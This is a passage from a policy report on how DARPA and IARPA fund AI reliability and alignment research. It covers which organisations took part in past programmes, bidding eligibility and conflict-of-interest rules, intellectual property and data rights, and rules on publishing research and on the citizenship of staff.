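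The total is 27 organisations, excluding NIST, if we include those that appear only as partners or team members. They are 14 universities, nine companies, two nonprofit research institutes (SRI and MITRE), one federal laboratory and West Point, the US Army's academy. No frontier company appears as a prime, confirmed subawardee or tester. Google appears once, as a contributor of training material. IBM is a borderline case because it trains its own language models, but they are not among the most capable.

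Some institutions have worked on several of these programmes. SRI worked on five of the eight: GARD, ANSR and AIQ, as well as XAI and TrojAI. Carnegie Mellon worked on four. Bidders probably benefit from experience with the agencies' paperwork and a record of finished projects, and a safety nonprofit founded in the past few years has neither.

UCLA's grant, described in UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientist Receives $2.8M DARPA Grant to Demonstrate New AI Model* (2024), comes to about $930,000 a year for two professors' research, and Kitware's SABER contract comes to $2 million a year. Awards of this size are unlikely to change a frontier company's plans, but they could pay for several researchers at a nonprofit.

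Kitware's contract to evaluate AIQ was worth twice as much as SRI's contract to do research for it. Evaluation is also the work that METR and some other safety nonprofits know best. Yet every tester on record is either a laboratory with a long-term government relationship or, in Kitware's case, an experienced defence research contractor. According to HigherGov, DARPA gave the Johns Hopkins laboratory its ANSR work as a sole-source order, without competition.

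### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA used frontier companies differently in the AI Cyber Challenge, which it announced in August 2023. Teams built systems that use AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA paid the teams mostly through prizes, though it also gave seven small businesses $1 million each to take part. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to provide the teams with technology and expertise, and the teams received credits for using commercial models.

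Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million. Academics, security firms and independent specialists did the research. Frontier companies were suppliers, and none had its own team in the final.

Under this arrangement, a frontier company only offers its usual product to some extra customers. It does not have to assign its researchers to a government project, report on milestones or let an agency decide what they study next. The government can cheaply give many teams access to strong models. A DARPA manager could arrange something similar for alignment research, with universities and nonprofits doing the work.

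Competitors could build a bug-finding system by sending prompts to a model and reading its replies. The same access is enough to test how a model behaves under attack or to try out a monitor that watches an AI agent's actions. Most interpretability research is harder to support because it requires access to the model's internals, and a company that opened those up would be exposing much more valuable property than a block of credits.

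The agencies also do not routinely provide models. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), DARPA told bidders that it did not expect to supply foundation models or access to them, and that performers would cover computing costs from their own budgets. Under the $2 million cap, a team that relied heavily on a commercial model would have less to spend on staff. CLARA leaves room for small suppliers. When somebody asked how to offer a limited component to other bidders, DARPA encouraged them to submit a one-page profile for teams seeking partners.

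### Gaps in the record

Agencies seldom publish subawards, so a frontier company or nonprofit could have worked under another organisation without appearing in public records. For example, DARPA's announcement of the ANSR teams does not mention West Point. The academy's share of the funding is public only because it reported that its researchers received $1 million of a $6.4 million award for a project with SRI, Carnegie Mellon and UCLA.

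Some of the lists are much more complete than others. IARPA published the names of all the organisations leading BENGAL teams, and none is a frontier company. Public records list 12 organisations for GARD, so at least five of the 17 selected are unidentified. AIQ's list is the least complete, with only one of its many research performers known, and a frontier company could be among the others.

As with XAI and TrojAI, an organisation known to be absent from a programme may have lost, never bid or been ineligible. Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR did not exist when DARPA opened GARD in 2019, so their absence from its first set of teams is not evidence about their willingness to work for the Pentagon. BENGAL, AIQ, SABER and CLARA are fairer tests because all three organisations existed when those programmes opened for bids.

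## Which organisations may bid

DARPA has no general rule against bids from frontier AI companies or safety nonprofits. It usually opens a solicitation to "all responsible sources capable of satisfying the Government's needs", which covers universities, companies and nonprofits without listing them. In government purchasing, a "responsible" organisation has the money, staff and record to do the job. DARPA used the phrase in *Disruptioneering* (2025), the general announcement under which it later issued CLARA, and in *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), a call for research on how AI agents communicate. For MATHBAC it encouraged small businesses and historically Black colleges to apply but reserved no money for them, so a small nonprofit competes directly with the largest contractors.

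An agency can restrict who may bid for a particular programme, as DARPA did by limiting AI Forge to universities. DARPA also rejects proposals for work that the bidder has already finished or that another US agency has agreed to fund. Its remaining exclusions mainly affect organisations close to the government and those whose other work for DARPA creates a conflict of interest.

### Government laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs

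MATHBAC bars FFRDCs, UARCs and government laboratories from bidding. DARPA planned to pay one of them to be the independent test team, outside the competition. *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025), a general call for ideas on AI and software, was less strict. It "highly discouraged" FFRDCs and UARCs from applying and allowed them awards only "by exception". DARPA gave fair competition as the reason. FFRDCs and UARCs do specialised work for the government that neither officials nor ordinary contractors can do, so DARPA treats them like the contractors that advise it.

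DARPA's *Proposer Instructions*, the standing rules for its broad agency announcements, allow an FFRDC to bid only if it shows that the private sector cannot supply the work. It also needs a letter from its government sponsor citing the legal authority that lets it compete with industry. Government laboratories and military academies must cite a similar authority. These conditions apply even to an organisation that joins a team as a subawardee. Some such bodies do qualify, as West Point did for its share of an ANSR award.

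DARPA changed its instructions to these organisations in March 2026, while bidding for CLARA was still open. SRI International avoids the problem because it bids as an independent nonprofit.

### Foreign organisations

DARPA accepts non-US bidders "to the extent that such participants comply with" nondisclosure agreements, security regulations and export control laws. A foreign institute may therefore lead a bid, but the foreign universities in XAI all worked under American prime contractors.

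IARPA's wording is more guarded than DARPA's. In the announcement for its online Solutions Marketplace, IARPA (2026) welcomes all US-based companies, universities, nonprofits and individuals. It separately allows foreign universities, research institutions and other entities to "submit video pitches" if they comply with both US export laws and those of their own country. DARPA's clause does not mention the bidder's home country.

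The two agencies also ask about foreign ownership at different points. Everyone who pitches to the marketplace must state whether a foreign interest could direct the organisation in a way that endangers classified information or contracts. They must also state, where relevant, whether the organisation has clearance to hold classified material. In *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), DARPA raises foreign ownership only for classified proposals. For unclassified research, it looks at the key researchers' foreign ties instead.

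The marketplace is a catalogue of projects that intelligence agencies can choose to fund. IARPA sets the conditions for bidding on its research programmes in each solicitation, so the marketplace's rules do not determine who may bid for them.

### Why an adviser or tester may not compete

An organisational conflict of interest arises when an organisation's other work could bias its judgment or give it an unfair advantage over rival bidders. A firm that helps an agency write a programme's goals could shape them to suit its own method. A firm that tests other teams' software could score it unfairly low or learn from their unpublished work.

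DARPA has a stricter rule. Many of its programme managers rely on contractors for what it calls scientific, engineering and technical assistance, and an organisation cannot provide that support to any DARPA office while doing research for the agency, even if the office has no part in the research programme. Every member of a bidding team, including individual consultants, must disclose such work, and the standing rules extend the disclosure to support that ended within the past year. If a team hides a conflict, DARPA can reject it without reading its technical proposal. Only the deputy director can waive the ban.

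This rule could apply to a safety nonprofit that accepts a contract to help DARPA plan an alignment programme. It doesn't apply to ordinary conversation, and in its 2026 office-wide announcement DARPA urges possible bidders to talk to programme managers before they submit anything.

Testing creates a similar problem within a single programme. MATHBAC's test team will write challenge problems for each research team, set the marking scheme and receive the teams' data, so it could hardly compete against them. An organisation that tests in one programme can still do research in another. Kitware, for example, tests other teams' work in AIQ and does research in SABER. But within an alignment programme, evaluation groups such as METR would have to choose between the two roles. If DARPA copied MATHBAC, it would assign testing to a government laboratory or an affiliated centre, and the nonprofits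 could only apply to do research.

DARPA told CLARA bidders that an organisation could lead one proposal and be a subawardee on another if it explained how it would protect each team's confidential information, keep the tasks separate and supply enough staff for both. This helps a small group with a rare skill that several universities want, although a group of 20 people would struggle to keep two teams' confidential information separate.

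### Conditions beyond formal eligibility

Any bidder for a DARPA award must register in the System for Award Management, the federal database of organisations that do business with the government. DARPA estimates that a new registration takes seven to ten business days on average and warns that some related steps can take up to a month. Foreign organisations can register too. Bidders for CLARA also had to declare whether they used certain banned telecommunications equipment, a rule aimed mainly at Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei.

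Accounting matters more, and the burden is heaviest under a procurement contract because of the audited accounting system. Grants require less, but a nonprofit that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year needs an independent audit of that spending. OTs are exempt from the federal cost accounting standards. CLARA and MATHBAC pay fixed sums for completed milestones, so a small organisation avoids most of the bookkeeping but must cover salaries until each payment arrives. If the work costs more than planned, the performer bears the loss.

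Indirect costs are expenses that a project shares with the rest of its organisation, such as rent, administration and legal advice. Since October 2024, federal grant rules have let an organisation without a negotiated rate charge up to 15 percent of most direct costs, or $150,000 on $1 million of salaries and travel. A nonprofit whose indirect costs are actually 30 percent would have to negotiate a higher rate or find the other $150,000 elsewhere. In 2025 the Pentagon tried to cap universities' rates at 15 percent, but a federal court blocked the policy. A fixed-price OT has no such cap, although DARPA must find the total price reasonable.

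DARPA also reviews the foreign ties of senior researchers before it makes a grant, cooperative agreement or OT for fundamental research (work whose results are ordinarily published). Each key researcher supplies a biography and a list of current and pending funding. This review is separate from the scientific one, so a proposal can pass the scientific review and still have problems with this one. For grants, DARPA also requires universities and nonprofits to have internal procedures for handling conflicts of interest and foreign talent programmes, through which foreign governments recruit researchers. Universities usually have an office for this, but a small nonprofit may have to write its first policy.

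Cybersecurity certification mainly affects procurement contracts. Under the 2026 office-wide announcement, bidders for a contract need Level 1 of the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification when they submit a proposal. DARPA may require a higher level, depending on how sensitive the information is. At Level 1 an organisation assesses itself against 15 basic practices. Level 2 has 110 requirements and often needs an outside assessor. Subcontractors that handle the protected information also need certification.

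| Condition | Procurement contract | Grant or cooperative agreement | OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal registration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounting | System must pass a government audit | Grant rules; independent audit from $1 million a year | Exempt from cost accounting standards |
| Indirect costs | Rates open to audit | 15 percent without a negotiated rate | No set limit if the price is fixed |
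| Review of researchers' foreign ties | No | Yes, for fundamental research | Yes, for fundamental research |
| Cybersecurity certification | Yes | No | No, but bidders must protect controlled information |

An OT is therefore usually the easiest agreement for an organisation new to government work to manage, but a prototype OT can require the performer to pay a third of the cost. Nonprofit research institutions, including nonprofit universities, are exempt from this cost sharing.

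### Help for first-time bidders

The simplest way for a group whose work fits no current DARPA programme to apply is through an office-wide announcement. DARPA's *Notice of Temporary Pause* (2026) suspended the Information Innovation Office's announcement in May because of internal reorganisation. DARPA closed that announcement in June, a day after the Information Processing Techniques Office opened its own. The new announcement accepts abstracts until June 22, 2027, and its research interests include reducing the "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests". A safety nonprofit can therefore propose alignment research under any of the usual types of agreement, without waiting for a dedicated programme.

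Bidders under that announcement start with an abstract, and DARPA invites those with promising abstracts to write a full proposal. This saves a small group weeks of work on an idea the agency does not want. DARPA's Strategic Technology Office also asks for an abstract first, and says the purpose is to "lower the administrative burden to entry". The agency rejects abstracts that contain only generic text, so a newcomer still has to learn what the office cares about.

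Three free services help with the paperwork. DARPAConnect offers online lessons on award types and proposal writing. APEX Accelerators, a Pentagon-backed network of advisers, helps organisations register, find solicitations and prepare for audits. Project Spectrum, a nonprofit effort funded by the Pentagon, covers cybersecurity. DARPA describes the last two as help for businesses, so a nonprofit would need to check which of their services it can use.

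Agencies also hold pitch days, at which organisations present ideas in person instead of starting with a long written proposal. At a DARPA pitch day in December 2024, 29 of the 42 awardees were new performers. This is good evidence that the agency can bring in newcomers when it tries, though it doesn't show how many of them were nonprofits or worked on AI.

IARPA asks for even less at the start. A pitch to its marketplace consists of a five-minute video, a form and five slides, and the organisation need not have registered with the government yet. IARPA collects pitches monthly and aims to reply within 30 days of the end of each collection. A successful pitch brings no money, but intelligence agencies can then fund the work without holding another competition. One of the marketplace's focus areas is AI security, including guardrails and "provable containment". The agency particularly wants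 to attract businesses. According to ExecutiveGov, its director, Russell Miller, wants IARPA to be the entry point for the intelligence agencies' technology needs and to draw on commercial innovation.

Newcomers remain at some disadvantage when DARPA judges the proposals. For MATHBAC, it considers a bidder's related experience and asks about other government sponsors, although this is the least important of the four criteria. Under CLARA's general announcement, the team's expertise counts towards technical merit, and there is no separate criterion for experience.

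### Three applicants for CLARA

CLARA is a good test of these rules because DARPA aimed it at reliable AI and offered only prototype OTs. Suppose three organisations had each wanted to lead a bid in spring 2026: an American safety nonprofit with 20 staff, a frontier AI company and an independent British safety institute.

| Step | American nonprofit | Frontier AI company | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
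| Type of organisation | Passes | Passes | Passes, subject to security and export law |
| Registration | Passes, if it starts early | Passes | Passes, through the international process |
| Conflicts of interest | Passes unless it also advises DARPA | Passes unless it also advises DARPA | Passes unless it also advises DARPA |
| Cost sharing | Exempt | Exempt, or pays a third, or adds a partner | Probably exempt |
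| Technical fit | Probably needs a partner | Depends on the proposal | Probably needs a partner |
| Review of foreign ties | Likely to pass | Likely to pass | May need extra safeguards |
| Signing and payment | Needs cash reserves | May fail over terms | Needs cash reserves |

The rules differ most among the three on cost sharing. The nonprofit is exempt but must include evidence of its status in the price proposal. The British institute is probably exempt too, since DARPA does not limit the exemption to American nonprofits.

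The company is exempt from sharing the cost if it is a "nontraditional defense contractor", meaning it has gone at least a year without working on a Pentagon contract subject to the full cost accounting standards. Earlier OTs do not disqualify it, because those standards do not apply to them. A company that failed this test would have to pay a third of the cost. CLARA's $2 million cap includes the performer's share, so the government would then contribute at most about $1.33 million.

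The company could avoid that bill by bringing in the nonprofit. The law waives the cost share if a nonprofit research institution or a nontraditional contractor participates "to a significant extent". For a nontraditional contractor, this means that its work is critical to the project's technical success. A small safety group with a necessary skill could save a large traditional contractor several hundred thousand dollars, which gives the group some bargaining power and a way to take part without leading the bid.

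The nonprofit might need a partner in any case. DARPA told CLARA bidders that connecting a machine-learning model to an outside reasoning system was not enough. Most safety nonprofits specialise in evaluation, interpretability or control, so one would be a stronger candidate as part of a university team that already works on logic. It could look for such a team through the one-page profiles DARPA invited. The British institute would face the same problem.

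The institute's location would cause further difficulty. When a bidder asked about adding a US citizen who worked abroad, DARPA answered "Yes, with potential risk mitigation". A team based entirely in Britain could expect at least as much scrutiny, although the rules do not exclude it. Joining an American university's bid would be safer. If the institute were part of the British government, as the AI Security Institute is, it would also need to ask DARPA whether the restrictions on government entities applied to it.

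For a frontier company, the hardest step may be agreeing terms after it has won. DARPA aims to sign agreements within 120 days of publishing a call, and it may end talks with a bidder that misses the deadline. The company's lawyers would have to settle the terms in that time, including DARPA's expectation that CLARA software be open source. A company that meets every condition can still be excluded by a separate decision, such as the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

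## Who owns the results

Once an agency and a performer agree on a price, they still have to settle who owns the work. American law treats patent rights and data rights separately. Patent rights govern who may use an invention, such as a new way of detecting hidden behaviour in a model. Data rights govern who may use and share recorded results, such as code, measurements and reports. A single interpretability tool can involve both. Under the Pentagon's standard terms, a licence to use a team's data gives the government no licence under the team's patents.

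### Patents

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own the inventions they make with federal money. The organisation must report the invention to the agency, choose by a deadline to keep it, and apply for a patent. If it fails to, the government can take ownership. In return, the government gets a free, irrevocable licence to use the invention or to have a contractor use it on its behalf. A company building a monitoring system for the Army could use a university's patented method without paying the university, but it would need the university's permission to sell the same system to a bank.

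The Act also gives agencies march-in rights, which let an agency require the owner to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. An agency can do this if, for example, the owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to use, or if public health or safety requires it. No agency exercised these rights in the Act's first 40 years, so they are a weak reason to turn down an award.

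Large companies get similar terms, which presidents extended to them in the 1980s. Pentagon contracting officers have used the patent and data rules in DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* since February 2026. Those rules include a separate patent clause for large businesses, under which the contractor also owns the invention.

The government's licence covers any invention that a performer conceives or first gets working during the funded project, whatever share of the cost the government paid. A company that arrives with an idea therefore gives the government a licence if it first gets the idea working with agency money, but not if the idea already worked. Subawardees own their inventions on the same basis. Defence officials proposing rule changes in the Federal Register (2010) noted that the Act explicitly applies to subcontracts.

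Nonprofits must also share royalties with the inventors, spend what remains on research or education, and usually get the agency's approval before transferring a patent. These rules matter little to most safety groups, which tend to publish their methods instead of patenting them. Data rights are likely to matter more to them.

### Four kinds of rights in data and software

The Pentagon supplements the Federal Acquisition Regulation with its own rules, known as DFARS. DFARS's *Rights in Technical Data—Other Than Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025) covers recorded scientific and technical information. *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025) covers programs, source code, algorithms and other material that would let somebody recreate a program. In both cases, the contractor keeps ownership and the government gets a permanent, non-exclusive licence whose breadth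 depends mainly on who paid for development.

| Rights | When they apply | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government paid for all the development | Use, change or publish the material for any purpose, and let anyone else do so |
| Government purpose | The government and the contractor both paid | Use it freely inside government, and share it outside for government purposes only; the rights become unlimited after five years |
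| Limited (technical data) | The contractor paid for all the development | Use it inside government, but not release it outside without permission, with a few exceptions |
| Restricted (software) | The contractor paid for all the development | Run the program on one computer at a time and make only the copies needed for that |

The government purpose category is the most likely to worry a frontier company. Under it, an agency may give the company's software to a rival for use on a government contract, if the rival is bound by a nondisclosure agreement or an equivalent contract clause. The agency may also transfer the software to a foreign government. Only commercial use is prohibited, and for five years the contractor alone may sell the software or license it commercially.

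The Pentagon's 2026 revision merges the data and software rules but keeps these four categories. It also states a policy of acquiring only the rights an agency needs. In *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, the law firm Miles & Stockbridge describes the 2026 revisions as technically temporary, so the details could change again.

### How the source of money decides

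If the contractor pays any part of the development cost, however small, the funding is mixed and the government gets government purpose rights. In the Federal Register (1995), the Pentagon rejected a suggestion to use a funding threshold, arguing that nobody could fairly estimate the government's share before the award and that checking it afterwards would require burdensome audits.

Officials apply the test at "the lowest practicable level", so rights can differ between parts of one program. Money that a company charges to its general overheads counts as private, even though the government may reimburse some of those overheads through other contracts. But if a performer overruns a fixed price and covers the difference, that spending does not count in the test.

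The government gets unlimited rights in some material regardless of who paid for it. This covers studies, analyses and test data if the contract specified that work, software manuals that the contract requires, and anything the contractor has already released without restrictions. This exception to the funding test is large for alignment research, since much of the work consists of running tests on models and reporting the results.

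A small for-profit company can get much longer protection for its data through the government's small business research programmes, SBIR and STTR. According to DoD, the government must protect data from these awards for 20 years unless, after the award, it and the company agree on a different period. Safety researchers who expect to sell a tool might therefore do better to form a company.

### Grants, OTs and IARPA awards

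Grants and cooperative agreements have simpler terms. The university or nonprofit owns the copyright in its code and papers, and the government may use them, or let others use them, for federal purposes. The government has similar rights to data produced under the award. These rights don't depend on who paid for which part and don't become unlimited after five years.

OTs leave the most room to negotiate because neither Bayh-Dole nor the DFARS clauses apply automatically. A company could ask for ten years of commercial exclusivity instead of five, or ask to keep an invention secret instead of patenting it. DARPA's *SBIR Sample OT for Prototypes* covers patents and data in separate articles, and bidders on some DARPA programmes mark up a model agreement to show the changes they want. Procurement contracts are also negotiable, but the government cannot accept less than limited rights in technical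 data or restricted rights in software.

Even for MATHBAC, which uses only research OTs, DARPA encouraged bidders to deliver all noncommercial software and data with at least government purpose rights. Bidders that relied on commercial software had to describe its licence and explain how the government could keep using it in later research.

IARPA belongs to the intelligence agencies, so the defence clauses do not automatically govern its awards. They can apply when a defence contracting office handles the contract, as the Army has done for some IARPA programmes. Otherwise the default is the general federal data clause, which has no category for government purpose rights. It normally gives the government unlimited rights in data first produced under the contract, even if the performer pays part of the cost. IARPA can set other terms in a solicitation, and has commonly asked for at least government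 purpose rights.

### A worked example

Suppose a university and a frontier company agree to build an interpretability tool for $5 million. The agency pays $3 million (60 percent) and the company pays the rest from its own funds. The university is the prime contractor and the company is its subcontractor. They sign a procurement contract with the standard DFARS terms on January 1, 2027, finish the tool at the end of 2029, and test it on a model that the company has not released.

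| Item | What the government gets | How the company could protect itself |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Government purpose rights until January 1, 2032, then unlimited rights | Pay for its own module separately and keep records |
| The model's weights | Nothing if the company does not deliver them; otherwise limited or restricted rights | Keep the weights on its own servers and list them as background property |
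| Activation data | Unlimited rights if the contract specified the tests | Agree to deliver summaries instead of raw data |
| The final report | Unlimited rights | Leave out details of the model's design |
| A new invention in the tool | A free licence for government use | Get a working version built before the project starts |

The five years start when the contract is signed, so the company would have only two years of commercial exclusivity after finishing the tool. If the agency ordered the development under a later option, the five years would start when it exercised that option.

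The government's rights depend more on how the partners divide the work than on its 60 percent share of the funding. If the university writes the analysis software with the agency's $3 million, and the company spends its $2 million on a separate module that connects the software to the company's model, the government would get unlimited rights in the analysis software but only restricted rights in the module. On a literal reading of the rules, the company could reduce the government's rights in the analysis software to government purpose rights by contributing as little as $50,000 to its development.

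**The weights** are the model's parameters and the company's most valuable property. The company developed them with its own money before the project, so the government has no claim to a copy unless the contract requires one. If the company did deliver them, the government's rights would depend on whether weights are software or technical data, which the DFARS clauses do not address. The government could use software on only one computer at a time, which would make a very large model almost useless to it, but technical data could circulate throughout the government. The company should settle in the contract which category applies.

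A planned release could change the government's rights to a company's software, because DFARS treats it as commercial if it will be on sale in time to meet the contract's delivery date. The government would then normally take the licence that the company offers its other customers.

Retraining a model is a bigger risk for the company, because the agency could claim government purpose rights in the altered version if it paid for part of the work. Alignment researchers often alter models, as TrojAI's testers did when they planted trojans. The company could avoid the problem by paying for the retraining itself or by using an openly available model.

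Interpretability tools analyse activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Activations are test data, so the government could publish them if the contract specified the tests. They are easy to overlook in negotiations because they seem to be a by-product. A full set would reveal the size of the model's internal layers and give outsiders material for studying how it represents information. A separate defence clause has also long allowed the government to order data generated under a contract for up to three years after the work ends, even if the contract did not originally require delivery.

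This demand is realistic. In DARPA's MATHBAC program, teams working on communication between agents must capture data from inside their models and share it with the independent testers by the sixth month. They must also use scientific models whose internals they can access.

### Listing the model as background property

Background property is what a performer brings to a project rather than what it creates there. Under a defence contract, a company protects this property by listing it in an attachment. DARPA asks bidders for a table with five entries for each item: what it is, how they will use it in the research, why they claim a restriction, which category of rights they propose, and who is making the claim. In the example, the company would list the weights, training code and design documents, state that it would use them only on its own servers, and give private funding as the reason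 for the restriction. The university, as prime, would add this list to its own.

After the award, the company can add an item only because of new information or an accidental omission that would not have materially affected the agency's choice of winner. It must also mark whatever it delivers. Under DFARS, the government presumes it has unlimited rights in unmarked technical data. A company that forgets to mark its data has six months to ask for a correction, and the government is not liable for anything it disclosed in the meantime.

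The government may still show data marked as limited-rights to contractors that help it oversee a programme. Those contractors cannot be affiliated with a direct competitor of the prime or its immediate subcontractors in the same programme, and the company can require them to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

The rules also protect a subawardee from its own prime. A subawardee can send restricted material directly to the government without showing it to the prime, and a prime may not use its power to award subcontracts as leverage to obtain rights in a subawardee's data. These protections would help a safety nonprofit working under a large defence contractor as much as a frontier company working under a university.

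A long list of restrictions can hurt a bid, however. DARPA's *Automated Discovery for Design and Control of Turbulent Systems (AutoDIDACTS)* (2026), a call for aeronautics research, includes intellectual property in its second most important criterion for judging proposals, which requires that restrictions not significantly affect the government's ability to use the technology. Restricting a model used only as a test subject should do little harm to a bid under such a criterion. Restricting part of the tool itself would be harder to defend, since the agency would be paying for something it could not freely use.

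### Open release, trade secrets and government use

A safety group can take government funding and still release its work, subject to any publication review in its agreement. The government's licence is non-exclusive, so a nonprofit could publish its code for everyone. Publishing it would give the government unlimited rights in the code, but a group that wants everybody to use its tool has little reason to object.

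Some researchers will care more about how the government uses their results. A method that locates the part of a model responsible for refusing dangerous requests could also help somebody disable those refusals. A nonprofit could publish the method under a licence that forbids military use, but the government would keep the rights it had already obtained through the award. Under an other transaction agreement (OT), the nonprofit could ask for a limit on military use, though a defence agency would have little reason to agree. Researchers who cannot accept military use should probably turn down the award.

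Companies have the opposite concern, and they may worry as much about the other performers as about the government. In AutoDIDACTS, DARPA expects teams to share relevant information with one another under a special agreement, and it may reject proposals that do not explain how they will do this. If DARPA ran an alignment programme the same way, a frontier company might have to explain its methods to a competitor.

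The university and the company in the example could also disagree about when to release the code, because the company's five years of commercial exclusivity would be worth very little if the university posted it online in the first month. Government rules do not resolve this, so the partners would have to agree on a release date before bidding. One compromise would be to publish the analysis software immediately and keep the connecting module private.

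The standard terms would do little for an agency that wanted exclusive use of a tool. Even when the government has unlimited rights, the performer can still use its own work, so the agency would have to rely on secrecy rules or a specially negotiated restriction. DARPA often wants wide release anyway. In its 2025 call for ideas, DARPA's Information Innovation Office promised open-source tools from its research on secure software. CLARA and AI Forge also favour open licensing.

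TrojAI shows how a programme can avoid most of these conflicts. IARPA published the programme's training models, and Reese and colleagues report that the datasets became a standard resource in AI safety research. Even the testers' contributions did not have to become government property, because Carnegie Mellon, which runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Pentagon, normally keeps the copyright in the institute's reports and licenses them to the government.

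IARPA could release the models easily partly because the government's own testers had built them. If a programme studied a frontier company's best model, the agency could still publish the tools and general findings, but the company would probably insist on keeping the weights and raw activations. If it did, outside researchers could not repeat the experiments without the company's help.

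## Publication, secrecy and the nationality of staff

A performer that owns its results may still need the government's permission to publish them. The main exception is for fundamental research, a classification that also largely determines whether foreign staff may work on a project. Alignment researchers often publish openly and work in international teams, so this classification could matter more to them than the ownership terms.

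### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology through American universities. The Pentagon and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, which found that much technology had leaked but that universities and open publication had contributed little. According to the Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data*, some agencies also stamped certain research "sensitive", a label with no basis in the classification rules, to keep foreign nationals out of it.

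In September 1985 President Reagan set a general policy in a presidential order known as NSDD-189, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. If national security required control of the results, an agency had to classify them, and consider doing so before making the award. Agencies could not otherwise restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Academics were relieved, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole.

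Restrictions on unclassified research grew again after the attacks of September 2001. Aftergood (2008), who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, described a June 2008 Pentagon memorandum as a response to complaints about these restrictions. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, reinforced it in the Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010). Both memoranda repeat Reagan's policy, which made an exception only for restrictions set by statute, but extend the exception to regulations and executive orders.

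The memoranda also tie the policy to the Pentagon's budget categories. Basic research counts as fundamental whether a university or a company does it, but applied research counts only if it takes place on a university campus. If a university and a safety nonprofit did identical applied work on interpretability, only the university's work could count as fundamental under this definition. This matters less in a programme such as CLARA, which DARPA described as basic research. DARPA's solicitations also use Reagan's broader definition, so a nonprofit doing applied work can still ask for it to be treated as fundamental.

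### How a project gets its label

Carter instructed programme managers to identify fundamental research before they issue a solicitation, so that contracting staff can choose suitable clauses. On its policy page *Fundamental Research*, DARPA promises that each solicitation will state whether the work is fundamental, and that fundamental awards will carry no publication restrictions, export controls or citizenship requirements.

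This statement is often a forecast. For AutoDIDACTS, its 2026 aeronautics programme, DARPA expected bidders to meet the goals through fundamental research but reserved the right to fund other proposals. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office-wide Announcement* (2025) told bidders that the agency could not yet say whether the work would be fundamental research and might fund both kinds.

Each bidder states whether it believes its research is fundamental and explains the results it intends to produce. The government alone decides whether to accept that view. If DARPA selects an AutoDIDACTS proposal that falls outside the definition of fundamental research, it can work with the bidder to change the plan. Otherwise, the bidder must accept restrictions to receive the award.

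Members of the same team can have their work labelled differently, and the prime must explain which parts are fundamental and why. Under Carter's policy, the prime and the subawardee first agree that the subawardee's unclassified work is fundamental, and the contracting agency then certifies it. Once it is certified, the Pentagon's restrictions on the prime do not pass down to the subawardee. This would suit an arrangement like TrojAI's, in which a defence contractor held an agreement while university researchers did much of the science. But a subawardee should get the certification before it signs, since a prime under a standard defence contract must otherwise pass on its publication restrictions.

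Whether research counts as fundamental can also change during a project. Carter told managers and performers to watch for changes in the character of the research. In its Strategic Technology Office announcement, DARPA warns that its security requirements will apply to any work that stops being fundamental.

The label also affects who will bid. Many American research universities refuse secret research on campus or keep it at a separate site, as MIT does at Lincoln Laboratory. Stanford's policy on openness in research generally rules out projects that require secrecy or exclude people because of their citizenship. Such universities would find it hard to accept a restricted award, which would leave more of the work to contractors. SABER's known performers are all companies, which fits this pattern, although its field tests of military vehicles would favour contractors anyway.

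### When the government reviews a paper

If the research is not fundamental, the team cannot share any project information with outsiders until DARPA approves it in writing. The rule covers conference talks and drafts sent to colleagues as well as finished papers. According to DARPA's *Public Release*, the team should apply at least three weeks before it wants to publish, giving the title, the authors, the event and a plain description of about 30 words. DARPA does not promise an answer within the three weeks. The wait is tolerable for a journal article but awkward in AI research, where people often post results as soon as they have written them up.

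Papers from unclassified fundamental research are exempt from this review, for both primes and subawardees. Press releases and other publicity are never exempt. The page's instructions for both kinds of research require performers to submit "all material intended for open publication", but the specific exemption should prevail. Under an older internal instruction, DARPA could put fundamental research through release review only if the deputy director approved and the agreement recorded it. A performer would still be wise to have the exemption written into its award.

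Under the DFARS clause *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a contractor on a procurement contract may not release unclassified information about the contract, or any related programme, without the contracting officer's written approval. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before release, and subcontractors apply through the prime contractor. Fundamental research is exempt only if the contracting officer has confirmed in writing that it qualifies and the project involves no "covered defense information", which broadly means controlled military or technical information. The Department of Defense reissued this part of its rules in February 2026, according to its *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, so a new contract may use different wording.

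### Classified, controlled and export-controlled information

People often use "restricted" for three separate legal regimes, which affect a research group in different ways.

**Classification** covers information that the government judges would damage national security if disclosed. Only people with a clearance and a need for the information may see it.

**Controlled unclassified information** is not secret, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect it. A defence agency's technical data about a vehicle's sensors could be an example. DARPA's standard terms require organisations to keep such information on computer systems that meet a federal security standard, encrypt it on mobile devices, and wipe or destroy storage media before disposal. Level 2 of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification is based on the same standard, which organisations doing fundamental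 research do not have to meet.

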